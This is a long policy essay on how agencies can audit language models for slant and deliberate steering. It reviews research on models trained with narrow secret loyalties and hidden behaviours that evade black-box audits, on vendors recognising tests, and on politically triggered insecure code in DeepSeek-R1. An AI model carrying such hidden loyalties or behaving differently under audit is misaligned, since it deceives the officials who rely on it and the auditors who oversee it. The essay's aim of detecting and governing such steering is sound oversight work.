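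Baselines can also change during an audit. The China Media Project found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the first R1, which was built on V3, did so for 30%. If a baseline changed like this halfway through data collection, the target could seem to have changed when it hadn't. The auditor should therefore send each question to every model within minutes. In the next audit, the auditor can tell whether the target or the baselines changed by comparing the target's new answers with both the stored and the new baseline answers. An open-weight baseline that the auditor runs itself stays fixed, but it gradually goes out of date.

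The judge model can be slanted too. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially related models, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used two judges, neither of them in the baseline pool. On the China questions, the judges' agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.39 on the four-point scale to 0.85 on the ten-point scale, though the overall conclusions never changed. But both judges were American and might score an American framing as neutral. An auditor can test for this by giving the judge invented answers that differ only in the country they favour, and by asking people from more than one country to rate a sample without knowing which model wrote it.

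### Two vendors side by side

An agency could also run two vendors' models in daily work and let officials read both drafts. This is most useful for finding omissions. Suppose each model leaves a relevant option out of 10% of briefings. If the omissions were independent, both drafts would lack the option in 1% of cases. If the second model misses it in 60% of the cases where the first one does, both drafts lack it in 6% of cases. That is still better than the 10% with one model, but six times the rate an agency would expect if it assumed the omissions were independent.

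Side-by-side use also exposes the kind of slant that Meta's chatbot showed, because a rival vendor has no reason to protect the same company. For example, an official seeking procurement advice would notice if one model kept recommending its own vendor's cloud service and the other didn't. If the two models suddenly start to disagree more often, at least one has probably changed, and rerunning stored prompts can show which.

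A single disagreement between two vendors' models is weak evidence of slant or steering. Carvão and colleagues found that vendors' models gave different readings of the same bill, with no sign that the differences were intended. An official with only two drafts also can't tell which one is unusual. Adding a third model can show which draft differs from the other two, but that draft may still be the correct one.

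A small slant is hard to distinguish from these ordinary differences. Suppose two models normally recommend different options in 20% of briefings, and a slant in one of them raises this to 20.5%. The agency would need to compare about 50,000 pairs of drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It can improve that chance by recording which side each model takes when they disagree, and by comparing subjects in which a vendor has a stake with subjects in which it has none.

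Agreement between models from different vendors can mislead. If both models were trained on the same slanted sources, a matching answer from the second makes readers more confident but gives them no new evidence. For important decisions, someone should still check the recommendation against sources that neither model supplied.

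## Steering that shows only under certain conditions

When an audit finds no slant in a model, an institution can often reasonably rule out steering that affects every answer. It is much less safe to rule out conditional steering, which appears only for certain topics, users, wordings or times.

### What a clean audit proves

The usual argument is that nobody has steered the model because an audit found no slanted answers. Its premises are that steering would slant some of the model's answers to officials, that the audit's prompts are a fair sample of what officials ask, and that the auditor sent enough of them and would have recognised a slanted answer.

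An audit's sample of requests isn't a fair one if it leaves out the conditions that trigger the steering. The steering might affect only advice on lithium mining, while the audit covers 200 other subjects. It might affect only requests from a minister's office, while the auditor uses a test account. It might depend on a phrase that officials use and auditors don't, or start three weeks before an election, after a spring audit has ended. An audit ten times larger would still miss the steering if it left out the same conditions.

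Let *q* be the share of the audit's prompts that meet the condition, *h* the chance that such a prompt gets a steered answer, and *d* the chance that the auditor recognises one. With *n* independently chosen prompts,

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × h × d)ⁿ

If *q* is zero, the probability of detection is zero however large *n* is.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a ministry draws a truly random sample of 3,000 requests from its own traffic, checks the answers and finds no steering. If the true rate of steered answers were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The ministry can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% in the traffic it sampled from. At Redbox's 30,000 messages a week, that still allows up to about 30 steered answers a week.

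A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 requests would reach Redbox's users about 16 times a year, but a test of 3,000 random requests would have only a 3% chance of detecting it. The costs below assume GPT-6 Astra's price and a thousand tokens per answer, and exclude grading.

| Random requests | Upper limit on the rate if none is steered | Chance of catching a one-in-100,000 behaviour | Cost |
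|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% | $150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26% | $1,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% | $15,000 |

The table's figures apply only if the auditor can recognise steering from a single answer, which is rarely possible with slanted advice. If steering raises the share of answers that recommend one option from 50% to 70%, the auditor needs about 47 answers that meet the condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. If one in 100,000 requests meets the condition, random sampling would take 4.7 million requests and cost about $235,000. An auditor who already suspected the topic could write 47 prompts that meet the condition and run them for $2.35.

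Averages over a whole ministry can also mislead. A behaviour that affects one request in 100,000 overall might affect one in ten on a single desk. A sample of 30 requests from that desk would include at least one affected request 96% of the time, so it makes sense to sample each desk separately. Repeating prompts is not a substitute for this, because if the 3,000 queries are 300 prompts sent ten times each, a clean result limits the share of affected prompts only to about 1%.

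Some statistical methods can estimate rare behaviour from a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest scores to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and that risk rises fairly smoothly towards the extreme cases. The second assumption may not hold for steering tied to a single name.

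An auditor can also estimate how likely the next request is to reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of requests. If 3,000 requests turned up 12 such kinds, the estimate would be 0.4%. Li, Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on this probability in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). The auditor can recalculate the limit after every request and stop as soon as it is low enough, without losing the statistical guarantee. But the guarantee covers only a fixed pattern of use, so it can't rule out an instruction that takes effect next month.

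### What auditors found when they knew what to look for

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor has to know in advance. They tested versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 in three sizes, each favouring a particular politician in one narrow kind of conversation. In those conversations the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

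The researchers used five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the opening words of its answer, started a private scratchpad for it, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well. They collected 30 answers per technique at each of five levels of knowledge, and checked by hand every answer that an automated judge flagged.

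| Level | What the auditor knew | Verified detection, by technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not who benefits | 0% |
| 4 | Who benefits, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% |

With 30 answers, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the five techniques lowers that limit to about 2% for each model. The 0% results at level 3 are the most surprising, because those auditors knew exactly when the loyalty would appear and still failed to expose it.

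These techniques mostly try to make the model reveal its loyalty, and a customer whose API accepts only chat messages couldn't use at least two of them. None is a paired-prompt audit, which might do better. When the researchers gave the auditor full knowledge of the medium-sized model and then replaced the politician's name with four others, the detection rate was 18% for the real one and 4–8% for the rest. But an auditor can make that comparison only after guessing both the politician and the condition. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination (the first two figures are invented), a full search would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad range of possibilities.

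The tests also produced false alarms. Of the 106 answers that the judge flagged in the fixed tests, the check by hand confirmed only 71. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. With full knowledge, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three altered models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was altered and 40% afterwards. There were only 20 conversations in each group, but an auditor without the unaltered version for comparison could easily have concluded that a clean model had been altered. Confessions are also unreliable, because models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions.

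The study shows that a narrow loyalty can escape these audits. It is weaker evidence about slanted policy advice from a leading model, because the test models were small and behaved in an extreme way, encouraging harmful action for the politician's benefit.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator try to identify it. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. Tools that examined the models' internal workings did no better than the best black-box tool. The investigator knew that every model was hiding something and was allowed ten guesses, so an auditor of a commercial model should expect a lower success rate. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, also appear in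 ordinary answers. The contrast with Lamerton and Roger's zeros suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on how often the behaviour appears.

### Methods that need more than queries

Two methods from 2026 look for a hidden behaviour without knowing its subject. Neither works through an ordinary API.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, compare a suspect model with the base model from which someone made it. They freeze the base model and attach a small trainable component, roughly equivalent to 16 extra tokens at the start of every prompt. They then train that component on 5,000 ordinary prompts to minimise

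L = average over prompts *x* of D_KL(suspect(· | x) ‖ adapted base(· | x))

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The component is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learns the most consistent one. If that is a hidden preference, the adapted model expresses it much more openly than the suspect did, and an ordinary audit can find it.

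This was tested on a small Llama model with a planted preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The share of Petri sessions that identified the preference rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. Larger trainable components also learned the preference, but they learned not to reveal it, and detection stayed below 50%.

The method requires the suspect model's next-token scores and a copy of the base model. Training used the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and the APIs that still return log-probabilities typically provide far fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the base versions of their leading models private. Talaei and colleagues describe the black-box case as an open problem. Even with full access, the comparison would miss a slant already in the base model.

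Their auditors also reported a bias towards nuclear energy in about a quarter of sessions, although nobody had planted one. Before amplification, the planted preferences turned up in only 33–37% of sessions, so an auditor would have had trouble telling the real findings from the spurious one. If a ministry ran 30 independent sessions and flagged a model whenever any session reported a bias, a 25% rate of spurious reports would lead it to flag practically every model. Talaei and colleagues instead count how many sessions find the same preference. That helps, but it can't show where the preference came from, since the base model may already lean towards nuclear power.

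Activation-matched finetuning, from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, needs even more access. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while processing a prompt. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each one by the remaining mismatch:

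s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

where hₗ is the set of activations at layer *l*. The reference has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not a behaviour that the ordinary prompts never triggered, so the score jumps where the suspect does something unusual. It also rises for prompts on neighbouring subjects. One test model reacted only to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but general prompts about Harry Potter stood out as well. An auditor could therefore find the right area without guessing the exact condition.

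The method detected planted behaviours clearly, but its results on real political censorship were modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored 4 to 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones. In DeepSeek-7B they scored only 0.9 to 1.8 above, depending on the measure, and neither of the two relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they caution that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

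### When the vendor can recognise a test

A vendor receives every prompt in an audit and knows which account sent it, so it could in principle treat a test differently from real work. The vendor can also distort the results unintentionally by training the model on a public benchmark used in the test.

Private test sets that draw on the office's own work and change with each audit reduce both problems. The auditor can also send the prompts from an ordinary staff account and spread them over working hours, so they look like everyday requests.

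Grading answers that officials have already received is better still. A vendor can't recognise a test made up of real requests, and the 0.1% limit from a clean sample of 3,000 then applies directly to the office's own traffic. But a real request has no counterpart naming the other side, so the auditor has to write one and send it afterwards.

The office can also check whether the model's answers depend on who is asking. It resends a sample of real requests, unchanged, once from an official's account and once from an unrelated one. If the answers differ more between the accounts than between two runs on the same account, the choice of account is affecting them. The cause may be harmless, such as stored chat history, so the office should rule that out first.

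### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

A conditional effect can appear in work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied only a phrase in the system prompt about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the prompt gave no such context, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

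CrowdStrike tested 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the context, five times each, for 30,250 prompts in total. Each version produced 250 programs, so the comparison is between about 68 flawed programs and 48, assuming the 19% also comes from one version. Treated as two independent samples, that gap has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 120 comparisons. The largest of many differences also tends to exaggerate the true effect. The conditional effect is still probably real, even if its size is uncertain. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied.

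A standard programming benchmark would not have revealed this effect because its tasks don't mention Tibet, nor would a political questionnaire, which has no coding tasks. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the environment where they will use it.

CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's service can have caused the flaws. It says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Training the model to follow Party values may have led it to associate certain names with bad things, and this association may have made its code worse. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presents the same numbers as showing how far the model is "designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That description may be fair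 for the refusals, but CrowdStrike's evidence doesn't support any claim about design for the insecure code.

### From slant to intent

Accidental and deliberate slant can produce identical answers, so collecting more answers often doesn't help to tell the two apart. Suppose, with invented odds, that for every model someone has steered, 20 others have the same slant by accident. If both kinds of model are equally likely to give the slanted answers, the probability of steering stays at about 5%, however many answers the auditor reads. Now suppose someone leaks an instruction that is 100 times more likely to exist if the model was steered. The odds of steering change from 1:20 to 100:20, a probability of 83%.

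The pattern of answers sometimes provides a little evidence of intent. Ordinary training data are an unlikely cause of a slant that benefits one obscure company. They are also an unlikely cause if the slant affects only one customer's accounts and all customers use the same weights. In either case, the cause could still be a misconfigured filter or a bad document store rather than intent.

Better evidence usually comes from elsewhere:

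- A leaked or published system prompt can state the aim outright, as Grok's did in February 2025.
- Staff can describe who asked for a change and why, though a former employee may know only part of the story or bear a grudge.
- A vendor's admission is strong evidence that something happened, because it is embarrassing. It is weaker evidence about who was responsible, since the company has an interest in blaming one person.
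- Timing can connect a change to a motive, for example if a model's answers about a merger shift the week after its vendor announces one.

Auditors can easily read too much into a model change that closely follows an event. If a model changes 2.4 times a year for ordinary reasons, the rate in one of the monitoring trials, it has a 4.5% chance of changing in the week after any given event. An auditor who looks at ten separate events has a 37% chance of finding at least one such coincidence.

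Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest*, a commentary on political pressure and AI companies, argues that a company may bias its model even if no government asks it to, because it expects faster approval of its models in return. This would still be steering, because the company acted on purpose, but the evidence would be inside the company and not in any government file.

The steps a model takes to produce an answer occasionally reveal whom it favours. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This makes the source of the slant unusually clear, but it doesn't show whether anyone told the model to consult those views.

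### How much of the budget hidden steering deserves

Some would say that an agency should spend nearly all its testing money on accidental slant. Researchers find some unequal treatment in almost every model they examine, while confirmed cases of steering are few. Testing for accidental slant also produces results the agency can act on. By contrast, doubling a random sample from 3,000 to 6,000 requests raises the chance of catching a one-in-100,000 behaviour only from 3% to 6%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that overestimating a rare failure can also misdirect auditing effort.

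The position paper takes the opposite view and calls secret loyalties a distinct and neglected threat. The small number of known cases is weak reassurance, because successful steering would stay hidden and anyone who attempted it would presumably target important decisions. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank constant ideological bias as the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and most about models that pursue someone's interests without a trigger, although they think current models can't yet do this in a sophisticated way. They may be too optimistic about constant bias, given how much one-sided rhetoric Phan and colleagues found in models that readily helped both sides.

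The case for spending mostly on accidental slant is still stronger, even for an agency that takes steering very seriously, because queries are a poor way to search for a condition nobody can guess. The exception is a condition the agency can guess. It could list 20 subjects in which the vendor, its owners or its home government has a stake, and write 50 pairs of prompts on each. Ten answers to every prompt would make 20,000 answers and cost about $1,000. These tests would detect either kind of slant, so the money isn't wasted if nobody has steered the model. For conditions not on the list, attestation or access to the weights would be a better use of money than a larger test.

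## Contract terms, attestation and running the model oneself

An agency that can't guess a hidden condition needs information beyond the model's answers. It can demand that information in the contract, ask for cryptographic proof of what the vendor is running, or run a model on its own machines.

### US procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-26-04, with instructions for purchasing staff on applying the order. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar description of the system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias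 tests.

The main criticism of the memorandum is that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Anthropic's own even-handedness score for Claude, for example, may not hold once an agency adds its own system prompt. Vendor evaluations and model cards are evidence about slant in the configuration the vendor tested. They don't cover later changes, and a vendor that had steered its model would be unlikely to disclose it on the model card.

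The General Services Administration (GSA) went further with contract clause 552.239-7001. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and announced the final version on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, an approved departure from GSA's regulations that doesn't have to wait for formal rulemaking. A deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, according to Koses (2026) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

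The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, which matters because standard terms often let a vendor change its product at any time.

According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must report within seven calendar days any "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the outputs worse or less truthful. The government also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and other factors it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

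Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government may test the system as deployed and configured for its own users. Earlier audits most often fell short on this point. Before replacing a model, the contractor must also use "reasonable efforts" to offer the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

### Who decides that a change is material

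The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If this clause had applied to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI served in April 2025, OpenAI would have identified the problem on Sunday 27 April and could have waited until 4 May to report it, five days after restoring the old model. Anthropic took more than a month to find its infrastructure faults that summer. A vendor that never tests for a particular slant may never identify it, in which case the reporting period would not start.

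The vendor is also the first to judge whether a change is material. Suppose an update raises the gap between two countries in a foreign ministry's sanctions audit from 1 percentage point to 6. The vendor's tests cover American party politics and show no difference, so it honestly concludes that no notice is needed. The ministry would have no evidence to object with unless it had stored its own results from before the update. An agency can avoid some of these disputes by writing the test and the limit into its order, for instance a gap of 5 points on a named set of prompts.

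Under version pinning, the vendor promises not to change the configuration behind a model name for a fixed period. This would be a stronger right than GSA's overlap period, which gives the agency time to examine a replacement but no right to refuse it. The vendors' public promises cover the weights but leave out most of the rest of the configuration, so a contract should also name the vendor's system prompt, filters, default settings, retrieval sources and routing. It would have to allow urgent security fixes, perhaps with same-day notice.

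An agency can't pin a model version forever, because vendors retire old models. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI planned to shut down Evals, its service for running tests on models, on the same day. An agency that had built its audit in Evals would have had to move it first, which is a good reason to keep test prompts and scoring rules outside any vendor's tools.

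Agencies that buy through an integrator get less protection. If the model's developer decides to retire it, the integrator only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

### From March to the final text

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was much stricter than the final clause on some points. The table compares four of the terms.

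| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Compliance with the principles, without that qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign models | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source parts |
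| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The neutrality duty first became stricter, then looser. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* points out that, without the words "commercial efforts", a contractor could no longer defend itself by citing its model supplier's ordinary practices. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft made contractors liable only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, and stated that they need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

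That last protection limits what the clause can do about steering, because a trained-in loyalty would be in the weights. The March draft came closest to addressing this by letting the government ask for existing documents on known biases, including those from commercial or personal considerations, endorsements and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". An honest contractor could use such a document to report a problem it had discovered, but one that had taken money to favour a supplier would have no such document or would not admit to having it. Contract terms can still help, because a false written answer gives investigators something to prosecute and makes staff less willing to go along.

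Another term addresses model substitution and slanted sources. In March, GSA wanted contractors to show which model had handled each request and why, and to provide links and excerpts for every document the model had retrieved. The final clause asks only for a summary of the routing decisions and retrieval sources that the system records. An official could still learn from this summary that a smaller model had written a briefing, or that all the briefing's evidence came from one think tank.

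### Objections from industry

GSA received over 75 comments by the August deadline, and many companies argued that the June draft put duties on the wrong firm. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), represents companies that sell to the government, most of which build on somebody else's model. These companies can't guarantee that the model is neutral, and its developer may not answer their questions. The draft would have required them to certify within 30 days whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, information that developers typically don't disclose to customers.

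BSA, a software industry association, called the neutrality principles infeasible and wanted the clause to apply only to the models' developers. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, by contrast, argued that the draft would burden publishers of open models, who may never receive any government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, rejected responsibility for those models and asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

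The companies are right that control is divided, though each has an interest in passing the duty to another. An integrator can answer for its own system prompt and document store but can't see a change in the model's weights. GSA's compromise leaves the main contractor responsible, requires only "best efforts" when it vets subcontractors, and passes duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor may therefore learn of a change no sooner than the agency does. An agency that buys through an integrator should also ask for notices directly from the developer.

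Civil-liberties groups worried instead that officials might themselves use the clause to steer models. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but objects that nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may also test for. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves a little room for an official to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did. Publishing the test questions and scoring rules after each audit would make such pressure easier to spot, but would require writing new questions for the next audit.

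In June, GSA also asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who could covertly change a model "without changing the contracting entity". Ownership rules reduce the number of people with a motive to do this, but they don't detect it. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would similarly set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. A French ministry with a French host would know more about who can change its model, but it would still have to test the model for slant.

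### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the question of what a vendor can change after delivery before the courts. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

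GSA released its March draft soon after the government's "very public breakup" with the company, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it. The draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the AI from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract.

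In a court filing in March, the government argued that Anthropic could alter its model's behaviour during military operations if it thought its limits were being crossed. Anthropic replied in April that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon can test the model beforehand. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation. Both decisions were interim, and neither court had technically inspected the deployed system.

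The two filings can be partly reconciled, because Anthropic's ability to change the model depends on when and where it runs. If the Pentagon runs Claude on a network with no connection to Anthropic, the company can't change it during an operation. But Anthropic also makes the next version, which the Pentagon will probably want to install. Testing that version first would be a good way to catch a broad change in behaviour, but a poor way to catch behaviour tied to a condition the testers hadn't thought of, as the studies of hidden loyalties found.

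The government's argument is also limited, because every developer of a closed model could in principle build something harmful into an update. To distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, the government would need evidence about the company's intentions, and openly refusing certain uses in a contract is different from secretly altering a product. Anthropic's assurance is limited too, since it covers only isolated deployments. It doesn't help an agency that uses Claude through the ordinary API, where Anthropic can change the configuration at any time.

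| Deployment | Who controls the weights | Who controls added instructions and filters | Can the developer change the running model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer, plus the agency's own prompt | Yes |
| Closed model on a commercial cloud | Developer or host | Developer, host and agency | Depends on who operates the service |
| Closed model on an isolated government network | Developer supplies them, the operator installs them | Mostly the operator | No, but it supplies the next version |
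| Open-weight model on the agency's servers | Agency | Agency | No |

In every row of the table, a contractor that manages the agency's application can change the system prompt and the document store. The table also leaves out dishonest or careless staff, whom both agencies and companies have. An agency that moves a model to its own network has fewer people to watch, and it should log their changes.

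### How attestation works

A contract gives an agency a promise about the configuration and grounds for complaint if the vendor breaks it. Attestation gives the agency evidence of the configuration before it sends each request. It relies on processors that can run software in a protected area of memory, which even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cai and colleagues looked to this kind of hardware partly because no test on text catches a determined provider.

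A check would run as follows:

1. The vendor fixes a configuration and gives the agency a reference value for it. An auditor may first inspect the parts, such as the system prompt and the filters.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected area. That software then hashes the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the settings before it uses them.
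3. The agency's software sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The processor produces a report that contains the combined hash, the nonce and a public key for an encrypted connection. It signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The agency's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hash with the reference value. If everything matches, it sends the official's request over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the protected area.

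The nonce prevents the vendor from replaying a report it made last month, before it changed the model. The combined hash works as a chain. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the parts in the order in which the server loads them, then

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and m₀ is a fixed starting value. Each value depends on everything before it, so changing one word of the system prompt gives a completely different final result. Had X's users reached Grok through such a system, with the prompt among the measured parts, their software would have rejected the server as soon as someone changed the prompt in May 2025.

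Attestation almost completely settles whether the parts it measures have changed. It also catches substitution, even when the vendor diverts only one request in a hundred, because each diverted request fails its own check. An audit from March still applies in June if the hash is the same. Dated model names and OpenAI's fingerprint codes don't provide that stability.

Attestation can't measure slant, because a slanted model also has a valid hash. It helps with steering if an auditor has already read the system prompt and filters and found nothing wrong, because the agency can then confirm that they haven't changed since. Steering already trained into the weights would still pass the check.

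### What attestation takes on trust

The agency has to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep the signing keys secret and to have designed the protected area well, and there is reason for caution about both. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. An attacker with those keys can forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which remote hackers lack but the vendor has, since it owns the building. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless vendor or a lone employee, but less well against a vendor willing to tamper with its own machines.

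The agency also has to trust the software that the hash identifies. If that software fetches further instructions from the internet after the check, the model's behaviour can change without changing the hash. An independent reviewer has to read the code and confirm that it can't do this. Even then, the check doesn't cover web search or outside document stores, because their contents change from day to day.

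Encrypting the data slows the computation somewhat, but the administrative burden is probably the bigger problem. A big model runs on many processors, and each needs its own attestation report. OpenAI returned 223 fingerprint codes for gpt-4.1 in two months. If each had stood for a new configuration, an agency would also have had to approve nearly four configurations a day. A vendor could reduce this burden by reserving servers for government customers and updating them once a month, but it could then no longer freely move work to whichever machines are idle.

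All of this requires the vendor's help, because an outsider can't make a server produce a report. Apple has offered something similar since 2024 for the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. It publishes the software that those servers run, and a device refuses to send data to any server that can't prove it is running a published version. Apple controls both ends of that connection and designed the system mainly for privacy. An agency buying from another company would have to negotiate for the same thing, and would have the most influence before signing the contract.

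A vendor could also give a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced an answer, which would remove the need to trust a chip. Computing such a proof for a large model takes far longer than computing the answer, so the method isn't yet practical for everyday work.

### Running an open-weight model

An agency that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need proof from a vendor. It downloads the weights, records their hash, and keeps its own copies of the serving software and settings. After that, the model changes only when the agency's staff or contractors change it, and the agency uses the canary queries to check its own team. If the hash matches that of other users' copies, the agency also knows that the developer didn't give it a special copy, so any steering would have to be in the version everyone received.

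An agency that runs a model itself still gets any slant in the weights, as researchers found when they ran DeepSeek-R1 themselves. It does gain better ways to look for slant, because it can set the temperature, read log-probabilities and compare the model's internal activations with those of another model. But in *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internals gave no advantage over the best black-box tool, so an agency shouldn't expect having the weights to settle whether someone has steered the model.

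The agency could also retrain the model to remove a slant, as Phan and colleagues did with a small model. It would then be deciding for itself what counts as neutral, and a future government could use the same method to make the model favour its own policies. The agency should keep the training prompts and have outsiders review them.

GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose training data and code stay private, from fully open models, whose training data and code are also public. With a fully open model, an auditor can sometimes trace a slant to its source, much as Waight and colleagues searched public training text for Chinese state media. Contractors must pass the foreign-control rules down to open-weight models but not to fully open ones.

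More than 230 companies signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models and arguing that closed ones can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The evidence on silent changes supports this argument. Some of the signatories also profit when customers run their own models. Nvidia is the most obvious example, because it sells the processors.

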